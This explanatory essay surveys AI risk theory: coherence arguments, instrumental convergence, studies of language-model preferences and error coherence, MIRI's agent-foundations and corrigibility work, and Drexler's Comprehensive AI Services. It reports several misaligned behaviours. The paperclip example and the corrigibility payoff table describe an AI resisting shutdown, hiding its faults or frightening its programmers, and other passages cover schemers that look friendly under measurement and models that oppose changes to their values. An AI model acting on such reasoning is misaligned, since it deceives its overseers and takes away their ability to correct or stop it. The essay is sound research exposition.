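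The claim that an AI maximises a utility function therefore predicts nothing unless we limit what the function can be about. The agent with the car has made a mistake if the function can only be about money, but if it can be about anything, no agent ever makes a mistake. Katja Grace, who also works on AI risk, replied that an agent that loses things it cares about still has a reason to become more consistent. In her view, the arguments describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour but don't guarantee it.

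Other defenders no longer rely on the theorems. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. Long engineering projects also run into unexpected problems, so an AI can finish one only if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same result. AI companies want to sell systems that can do this, and they train for it.

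This is a better argument than the one from money pumps, because it concerns how developers make AI. It gives much stronger reason to expect an AI to persist within a task than to pursue a single goal across all tasks. Stockfish does nothing between games to improve its chances in the next one. A coding agent could likewise work relentlessly until its program ran correctly, and then stop.

### Why almost any goal might lead to conflict

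Bostrom contributed two ideas that connect an AI's goals with danger. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He was answering the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it does not imply that bad goals are likely, and it allows for a kind superintelligence.

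His other idea, instrumental convergence, is that AIs with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Omohundro had already listed several of these "drives": an AI would try to preserve itself, improve itself, behave rationally, acquire resources and keep its goals from changing.

Bostrom's famous example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it expects a million paperclips if it keeps running, 200,000 if its owners switch it off and finish the job themselves, and none if they change its goal to making staples. It evaluates all three futures with its current utility function, so it ranks the change of goal last. Suppose also that resisting a shutdown has a 60% chance of success, and that a failed attempt still leaves 200,000 paperclips. Even with no fear of death, the AI would resist, because resisting gives an expected 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4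 × 200,000 = 680,000 paperclips, compared with 200,000 for accepting the shutdown.

A more modest goal may not help. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down can never be certain that it has counted correctly. If it maximises the probability of success, it has a reason to keep counting and to acquire more equipment for counting.

The claim that "most" utility functions have these effects is weak because there are infinitely many utility functions, and Shah's construction produces endless ones for which money and power are useless. Developers also do not choose utility functions at random. An AI has little reason to take over a power station if its goal ends this afternoon or concerns only its own behaviour.

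MIRI replies that developers cannot yet reliably choose an AI's goals. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until junk food was invented. Training an AI on a sensible objective might similarly leave it with some other goal that merely went along with good scores in training. Useful goals are also mostly about the outside world, where other people can get in the way. Experiments can help show how far real systems fit this description.

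### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

The team then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each event an average utility μ and a spread σ, and predicts that a language model will choose x over y with probability

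P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, P is about 76%. When no set of numbers predicts the choices well, the preferences are inconsistent.

The fitted utilities matched the choices of more capable models more closely. In the largest models, preferences formed a circle, like the one with the boat, the car and the piano, in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

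Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The wording may explain part of this. The questions presented each option as an observation about the world, so a model that reads that many people have survived malaria might reasonably infer an outbreak. The results on Omohundro's drives were mixed. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, but they rated coercive power lower.

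A model's ranking of events need not affect what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome each entry supported preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

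The models could have done better work, since what they produced when the prompt simply urged them to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with work from the ordinary prompt. They also reacted to some consequences. Work that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. The seven models included no flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the strongest systems might behave differently. But the experiment is good evidence against treating a consistent ranking as a motive.

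Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, and they were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a tedious job, such as putting words in alphabetical order. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. These choices did affect what the models did next, but avoiding tedious work falls far short of having a plan for the world.

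Several other teams have found more consistency in stronger models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tried to predict a model's decisions in one kind of situation from its answers in others, and did better with more capable models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions directly and found that models complied more when they reasoned before answering. Yet a prompt that put models in a mildly fearful mood stopped them from gambling altogether. If one sentence can change their attitude to risk this much, the models do not seem to have a fixed utility function.

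The consistency also has limits when nobody is trying to frighten the model. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues inferred preferences from models' decisions under uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues summarise the finding as only moderate coherence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models can be coherent about economic content and still be influenced by details that should make no difference. It also reports training a chosen attitude to risk into an open model and then recovering it from the model's responses to choices not seen in training, so developers can set at least part of a model's utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate how much a given person would value flights, apartments and hotels,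 and no single utility function could reproduce the estimates. Because this tests how well models describe somebody else's preferences, it is only indirect evidence against their having their own.

### Steady pursuit of the wrong goal, or a hot mess?

Preferences are one place to look for a unified optimizer, and mistakes are another. An AI with a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a muddled one should go wrong in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula:

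error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have a total error of 4. The team's measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

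They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But when they compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, though about as accurate.

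The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the size of these models increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

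Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about developers training an AI to pursue a badly chosen goal, and think that problem deserves relatively more attention.

The conclusion drew immediate criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that the measure ignores how often a model fails, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as nearly 100% incoherent despite being almost perfect. He also thought most experiments showed coherence holding steady or rising with model size. A commenter added that good play in many games is deliberately random, so an excellent poker player would look incoherent too.

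*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about long reasoning. It suggests that a short chain of reasoning may make only a few of the possible answers look plausible, while a long one can justify almost any of them. If so, the pattern would come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post, which the team revised, but he defended the research. He argued that laboratories work hard to reduce the number of errors but not to change the mixture of bias and variance in those that remain, so the mixture is worth measuring. If a model's unintended goals differ from one run to the next, its copies are less likely to work together towards any of them.

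The two sides also disagreed about an AI that hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein said that such a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM replied to another commenter that a schemer could look friendly while researchers were measuring it. This criticism seems right, because an AI that answers test questions honestly to gain trust makes no unusual errors for the formula to divide up.

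The results on preferences and on errors are compatible. A person can rank health above cake whenever asked and still break a diet in a different way each week. The classic picture predicts that an AI will keep returning to one aim, but neither kind of experiment followed an AI for months to test this.

An AI may not need that much unity to be dangerous. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, people, organisations and AI systems to be less coherent. A commenter on RobertM's post found this believable, reasoning that Google is far more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but probably less coherent. The commenter expected superintelligence to be disastrous even if it was very incoherent in this sense.

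## Which problems did the single-agent picture put first?

If one AI will decide the future while pursuing a single utility function, its makers have to work out what that function should be and how to keep the AI pursuing it. Yudkowsky worked on both questions at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed MIRI), which he founded in 2000.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people, do them no harm, and stay that way however intelligent they become. His default scenario was a single "seed" AI that would improve itself until it had nearly absolute physical power over the world. He concentrated on this scenario because he thought self-improvement would probably produce a single AI, not because he considered it the hardest case to plan for. When he listed the assumptions that designers of Friendly AI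 should make to leave a margin of safety, he classed a single AI as the optimistic assumption. The cautious one was a population of AIs with different goals, because one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage.

An AI with that much power would act on its makers' moral mistakes as well as their insights, so Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to avoid having programmers choose its values. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what Fred would ask for if he knew the facts, and to do something similar for all of humanity. It would look for "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and it would act where those improved wishes agreed.

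Agreement was a matter of degree. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a confused one held by 60%, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut itself down. Before the programmers gave up control, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it.

This plan needs an AI that nobody can overrule. If several AIs had comparable power, humanity's extrapolated wishes would be one bargaining position among many. So Yudkowsky imagined a project that finished its AI before anyone else built one that could improve itself. He admitted that under this plan a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He tried to discourage debate about what such an AI would do by charging people on his mailing list $10 to discuss it for 48 hours.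 Two days after writing the essay, he declared part of it obsolete.

The technical side worried him more. An AI that maximises a fixed utility function will not let anyone change that function, so he wanted a goal that people could keep correcting as the AI rewrote itself. MIRI's researchers were still working on this ten years later.

### Six problems for a reliable agent

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's research programme. The paper's original title began "Aligning Superintelligence". According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the new title, for a 2017 anthology, was meant to distinguish it from a second agenda.

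Soares and Fallenstein modelled their approach on the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer could finish that search, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought no one had yet given a comparable description of general intelligence, and they named six topics on which progress seemed possible.

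| Topic | Question | Assumption that makes it urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains the agent? | A capable agent will exploit any gap between its goal and the real world |
| Decision theory | How does an agent work out what would happen if it acted differently? | An AI could reason badly about this and still be powerful enough to do great harm |
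| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical claim that nobody has had time to check? | People will have to trust an AI's reasoning where they cannot supervise it |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor more intelligent than itself? | People will build the first general AI, which will then build or become a superintelligence |
| Corrigibility | What would make an agent accept correction? | Programmers will make mistakes, and most goals give an AI reasons to resist repair |
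| Value specification | How can an AI learn what people want? | A superintelligence will find unintended ways to satisfy a badly stated goal |

The problem of world-models arises because the standard mathematics puts the agent outside its world. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, an ideal predictor considers every world that a computer could simulate and favours the simpler ones, but it is not part of any of them. A real AI runs on a machine that it might alter. If its goal concerns only what its camera shows, it may do best by putting a picture in front of the camera. A goal about the world itself is difficult for another reason, which is that the AI's understanding of the world can change. If an AI's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as an arrangement of carbon atoms, it has to decide what counts as diamond once it learns that atoms are not the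 basic units of physics.

Logical uncertainty is more familiar. A person may know exactly how a complicated machine of ramps and levers is built and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that anyone who knows the design also knows everything that follows from it.

Soares and Fallenstein warned that it would not be enough for an AI to understand human values. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Today's language models understand that a request to cure cancer does not include permission to kidnap test subjects. This removes much of the difficulty of specifying human intentions, but whether an AI will act on what it understands remains an open question.

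Some readers doubted that theory could come first. Engineers learned to build long bridges and aircraft by combining physics with much trial and error, and people reason well enough without a rigorous theory of counterfactuals or of their own place in the world. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that somebody might build a superintelligence using methods nobody understood. They thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it, which is why they started on the theory early.

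### Can an agent trust its successor?

Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind more intelligent than one's own. An AI that designs a better AI cannot list in advance everything its successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as clever as the successor. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. MIRI's *New report* (2015) treats Vingean reflection as one part of ensuring that an intelligence explosion serves human interests.

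Suppose an AI called Parent takes an action only after proving mathematically that the action is safe. It wants to build Child, which is faster and cleverer but follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. Parent would like to reason as follows:

1. Child will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever Child proves is true.
3. Therefore Child's actions will be safe.

Parent cannot establish step 2. Since Child uses Parent's axioms, Parent would have to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove even its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that if such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. So if Parent could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, it could also prove 0 = 1,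 and its axioms would be inconsistent.

This is the Löbian obstacle. Parent can avoid it by giving Child weaker axioms, which Parent can prove sound from its own stronger axioms. But Child would then have to weaken its own successor in the same way, and a long line of self-improving machines would gradually lose the ability to prove things. MIRI wanted agents that could pass on their full standards at every step. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this "tiling", after a pattern that repeats across a floor.

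One objection is that real AI systems don't prove theorems before they act. Soares and Fallenstein replied that engineers use formal proofs when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that many of the same obstacles had appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, took a probabilistic approach. They credit Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance will never strictly prefer to modify itself, if its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying because such an agent leaves no decisions to a later self that it would need to trust.

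An agent that makes its decisions one at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, green has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red and misses the better outcome. Demski and colleagues can prove their result for this kind of agent only by assuming that such traps don't occur, and they describe their theorems as sketches that are far from practical advice. The hard part is now coordination rather than logic, and two separate agents would face the same difficulty.

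### The off switch

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it reasons not to. They studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that shuts the AI down. The AI should do its job well until someone presses the button, and then stop. It should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to, and any new AIs it builds should obey the button too.

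In their model the AI acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. It receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff, c, if somebody does and it shuts down. If p is the chance of a press, its expected utility is

EU = (1 − p) × normal utility + p × c

Suppose honest work is worth 100 units of utility and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The AI could give up 5 units to hide its faults, which would cut that chance to 10%, or to frighten the programmers, which would raise it to 90%.

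| Payoff for shutting down | Work honestly | Hide faults | Frighten programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | **85.5** | 9.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | **189.5** |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |

If the payoff for being shut down is 0, the AI does best by hiding its faults, which is worth 85.5, compared with 50 for honest work. If the payoff is 200, it does best by frightening the programmers into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the AI can avoid the button at some loss, a low enough payoff makes it prefer to do so, and if it can get someone to press the button at some loss, a high enough payoff makes it prefer that. An AI that wanted to be shut down could do something harmful on purpose so that its programmers would shut it down.

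The idea of setting an AI's payoff so that honesty is its best choice comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. If the AI gets the same utility whether or not it is destroyed, it has no reason to go after the detonator.

Indifference creates its own problems. An AI that does not care about the shutdown button has no reason to repair it. Burden et al. add that it may take large risks. Suppose the AI can choose between ordinary work worth 100 and a project with a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Both are worth 100 on average. But if the AI expects its programmers to shut it down after a failure, and shutdown gives it 100, the project is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 190. The AI will therefore choose the project and rely on the programmers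 to shut it down if it fails.

Soares and colleagues also rejected two simpler remedies. The first was to penalise deception, but they argued that the AI would then look for ways to mislead people that fell outside the programmers' definition of deception. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second was to leave the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it had to learn from people. But an AI told to learn what gives humans the most inner satisfaction might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

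Soares and colleagues left the shutdown problem open, and philosophers have since taken it up. Elliott Thornley calls it an engineering problem that decision theorists should help to solve. He has proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, which is the kind of gap in preferences that a utility function rules out. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) instead proposes an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Goldstein recognises that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this danger is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared.

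### Two programs that read each other's code

The agent foundations researchers also considered other agents. Their work on decision theory relied on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player then gets 1 more point by defecting, whatever the other does.

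If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, both will make the same choice. Each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so cooperation is clearly better. Standard causal reasoning still recommends defection, because neither player's choice can physically affect the other's. Soares and Fallenstein considered this a mistake, but they found it hard to say what should replace causal reasoning. The opponent might run the same method in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time.

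In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, among them Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, found a way for programs to cooperate without being copies of each other. Each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It can't find such a proof for a program that always defects, so it defects too, and no opponent can exploit it.

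Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate, even though each must first find a proof that the other cooperates. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates", let B mean "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □ for "there is a proof that".

1. By the design of the programs, A is true exactly when □B is, and B is true exactly when □A is.
2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate, □(A and B). It contains a proof of A and a proof of B, so each program finds what it is looking for, and both cooperate. This gives: if □(A and B), then A and B.
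3. The programs' logic can carry out step 2 for itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B" outright.
4. Both FairBots find that proof, and both cooperate.

In this case, the theorem that stops Parent from trusting Child lets two unrelated FairBots cooperate. Parent needed a guarantee about everything Child might ever prove, whereas a FairBot needs a proof of only one statement. The result is an idealisation, because this FairBot can search through every possible proof. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 2 when it could score 3 by defecting.

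Soares and Fallenstein cite the result as progress, but write in a footnote that game theory "informs, but does not define, this area of research". They wanted a procedure that finds the best action in any setting, and games with a second player were a good test of it. They did not ask what happens to everybody else when AIs become good at cooperating. If two rival power stations let FairBots set their prices, for example, the programs might cooperate to keep electricity expensive.

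### Did the picture choose the problems?

Soares and Fallenstein give four criteria for MIRI's choice of these six topics, none of which refers to a singleton. The problems had to be tractable, meaning that researchers could make progress immediately; uncrowded, meaning that others were not already solving them; focused on alignment rather than on making AI more capable; and unsafe to hand over to an AI.

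MIRI's criteria for choosing research problems could have led it to exclude multi-agent research whatever it believed about the future. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community was already studying it. Economists and computer scientists had been studying markets, auctions and negotiation between programs for decades, so much of that work would have been excluded for the same reason.

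Still, the singleton does appear in the text. Soares and Fallenstein worry about an AI that behaves well until it gains "a decisive advantage", and about agents with "a dominant ability to determine the future". Their rule about delegation also depends on the expectation that AIs will take over AI research, for which they cite Good. They rely much more on the unified optimizer. They open by arguing that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and the 2015 version of the shutdown problem arises only for an agent that maximises expected utility.

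If the same researchers had expected a multipolar world, they would have had more reason to study decision theory, because AIs that can inspect one another's code would interact every day. The shutdown problem would remain, since each owner would want a working off switch, but a single failure would matter less if other AIs could contain the damage. Vingean reflection would have dropped the most in priority, because it matters a great deal that the first self-improving AI reasons correctly about its successor if nobody will be able to stop that successor, but much less if many other AIs are watching.

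### From theorems to a call to stop

The success of deep learning soon changed MIRI's plans. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed eight research topics for systems that learn from data as modern ones do. When MIRI announced this agenda in *New paper*, it said it would spend about half its time on the work, in case advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of existing methods.

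Several of the eight topics concerned AIs that do less on their own. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty should not cook the cat, even if no one has told it that the cat is not food. It could notice that it is unsure and ask, or it could treat unusual cases as forbidden. Another topic was "mild optimization", or building an AI that stops once it has done a task well enough. Taylor and colleagues were looking for ways to avoid building a unified optimizer at all. But each topic still concerned one system and its operators, the same arrangement in which developers train and test a machine-learning model.

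The older programme had its greatest success later in 2016, when MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published an answer to much of the problem of logical uncertainty. Their algorithm, the logical inductor, treats the probability of a mathematical claim as a price in a betting market. It sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. It thus describes one ideal reasoner as a market of competing traders. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but it showed how the problem could largely be solved in principle, roughly as Shannon had done for chess.

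In 2018 Garrabrant and Abram Demski restated the remaining problems in *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated essays. Their character Alexei plays a video game from outside it, seeing it through a screen and safe from harm, much like the agent in standard decision theory. Emmy lives inside her world and is made of the same material as everything else in it. She cannot keep a complete model of that world in her head, because her head is part of it. Garrabrant and Demski grouped trust in successors, corrigibility and value learning as problems of delegation. They also gave new prominence to conflict inside an agent, where a part created to help with one task pursues a goal of its own, which brought a question about multiple agents into research on the single agent.

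MIRI itself was losing confidence. In 2020 it reported that a research effort it began in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy work and public communication over technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This pessimism comes partly from the failure to solve corrigibility. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a LessWrong post that reprints parts of the book's online supplement, says that working on the problem convinced MIRI's researchers that alignment is difficult. One reprinted chapter, *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, argues that simple definitions of corrigible behaviour fail even in toy models, and that real systems will probably be messier.

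In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thought existing techniques were not on course to achieve even that.

In 2004 Yudkowsky hoped that a careful project would build superintelligence first. MIRI now wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence. If whoever builds the first one will lose control of it, even a careful project gains nothing by finishing first, so this reversal doesn't require a new view of how AI will develop. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that people can conclude that building a superintelligence now is reckless, and that "everyone should stop", without sharing its degree of confidence about alignment.

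Critics answer that MIRI has concluded too much from its own failure. The *Corrigibility* paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility, and agents with gaps in their preferences may be easier to switch off. MIRI replies that an AI useful enough to matter will be good at getting past obstacles, including attempts to correct it. Developers could train the AI to make an exception when they want to change it, but MIRI expects this to be fragile because it would conflict with everything else the AI had learned to do.

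## What did Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services offer instead?

MIRI's researchers were trying to make a powerful agent safe. Some critics asked why anyone would need such an agent if a less ambitious kind of AI could do the same work.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this in a long critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his example of Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. Karnofsky called software like this a tool. *Tools versus agents* quotes definitions in which tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then explains the result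 to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If an AI that has to prevent human suffering found two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease, an agent would kill everyone if that plan scored higher. A tool would display both plans, and people could choose the cure.

Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of AGI. But people would have to check a tool's answers, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the tool's summary might leave out the one drawback they would care about. Many useful systems also have to act by themselves, and few people would buy a driverless car that needed approval for each maneuver.

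K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a broader alternative that could include such cars. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, across the hall from Bostrom. Minsky, who had chaired his doctoral committee, urged him around 1990 to write up his thoughts on AI safety. In a talk called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) admitted that he had procrastinated for decades. His report of the same name, about 200 pages long, appeared in January 2019 (Drexler, 2019).

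In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, a service is a task that an AI system completes in a limited time with limited resources, such as translating a book or driving a passenger home. Some services require agents, since a car that drives itself has to plan and make decisions. But in this model, agents are one kind of product that AI developers make, and progress in AI does not depend on them.

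### AI research as a list of tasks

Good had imagined a machine that designs a better machine, and later writers usually took this to mean an AI that rewrites itself. Drexler thought they had confused the improvement of a technology with the improvement of one particular system. His own argument has three steps:

1. Progress in AI will let people automate more and more human tasks, and eventually all of them.
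2. AI research consists of human tasks, such as inventing training methods, designing chips, writing benchmarks and testing finished products.
3. Progress in AI will therefore automate AI research, and each advance will speed up the next.

No system has to modify itself for this to happen. For example, one program might search for better neural network designs. Developers could use its best design to train a translator, which never changes after its release, while other developers use the same design to build a better search program that replaces the old one. Drexler pointed out that by 2017 researchers already had programs that designed some neural networks better than people could. He expected this feedback to get faster until there was no obvious limit to the speed of progress. Yudkowsky had placed the intelligence explosion inside one machine, but Drexler placed it in a whole field of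 research.

Drexler's argument is about how people build AI and doesn't settle who will control it. He thought automated research was compatible with strong or weak centralisation. One company could own every service, which could give its owners as much power as whoever controlled a single superintelligent machine.

Any fixed list of services would have gaps, so Drexler included a service that develops new services. If an olive grower wants a program that grades oil by its smell, and nobody sells one, development services can interpret the request, suggest a method, train and test the program, and monitor it in use. The whole collection can therefore acquire any ability that a general agent could have, even though no single service has them all. Drexler explained in his talk that he used "comprehensive" in place of the "general" in AGI. He avoided the older term because people take it to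 mean an agent.

He also thought the word "intelligence" had misled people. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. In humans the two abilities go together, but AI developers can separate them. If a thousand self-driving cars each drive for a hundred hours, the manufacturer has 100,000 hours of experience to learn from. It can train better software at its headquarters, test it, and send the same version to every car. No car has to learn on the road, so its behaviour stays as it was during the tests. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic account, describes this refusal to model AI on people as central to his thinking.

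Drexler's favourite example of superintelligence without agency was translation. A perfect translator would need to understand chemistry, history and human motives, and might know more about the world than any person, but it would still only turn one text into another. Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the fear of instrumental convergence. If great intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve one that takes ten seconds to complete, and gathering resources or resisting shutdown would only hinder that goal.

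Drexler accepted that such drives would still exist. Companies that use AI services will want more money, and developers will keep the software that earns it. An economy already behaves somewhat as if it wanted to grow, which Drexler compared to a plant turning towards the light. He thought it a mistake to treat the economy's tendency to grow as the will of a single agent.

### How services would design a footbridge

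Engineering looks like a hard case for Drexler, because a good engineer has to understand the world, make plans and persuade people, which are the abilities that make a superintelligent agent frightening. He divided the work among separate services. If a town council wanted a footbridge over a river, the project might go like this:

1. A conversational service asks the council what it wants and writes an informal description.
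2. Another service turns the description into technical requirements, such as the span, the load and the budget.
3. Several design services propose bridges. Simulators test each proposal and score it against the requirements, and the designers revise the weak ones.
4. Critics, which developers have trained to find faults, look for anything the simulators missed, such as a deck that becomes slippery in frost.
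5. An approval model predicts what people would think of each plan. It might warn that residents would object to closing the only path to the school for a year.
6. The council compares the surviving designs, with their costs and risks, and chooses one. After construction, other services monitor the bridge and report any problems to the developers.

A general agent given the same request would have to do all these jobs too. Drexler argued that putting them inside one opaque system hides the complexity without removing any of it. When the jobs are separate, engineers can test the critics separately from the designers, replace a bad simulator, or get a second opinion from a rival service. Involving the council also adds little work, because finding out what the client wants is already part of designing a bridge.

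The approval model would learn from news, novels, court records, advice columns and other writing in which people react to what others do. Because it is a predictor, it has no goals of its own to protect. Drexler recognised that it has an important limit, because it can assess only predicted consequences. If no simulator predicts that the bridge will flood the school, the approval model will not flag the problem.

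Drexler also considered how an adviser might manipulate its client. If developers reward a design service for the results it achieves, it can raise its score by persuading the council to accept its plan. He proposed judging each plan by how well it would work if the council accepted it, so that persuasion wouldn't raise the score. He warned that competition might push companies to reward persuasion anyway, since the best advice often doesn't sell best.

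### Can a group of rational agents act as one?

Many safety researchers had assumed that a collection of superintelligent agents would in effect be one large agent. Drexler thought the case for this was extraordinarily weak. Even if every service had a utility function, the group might not have one.

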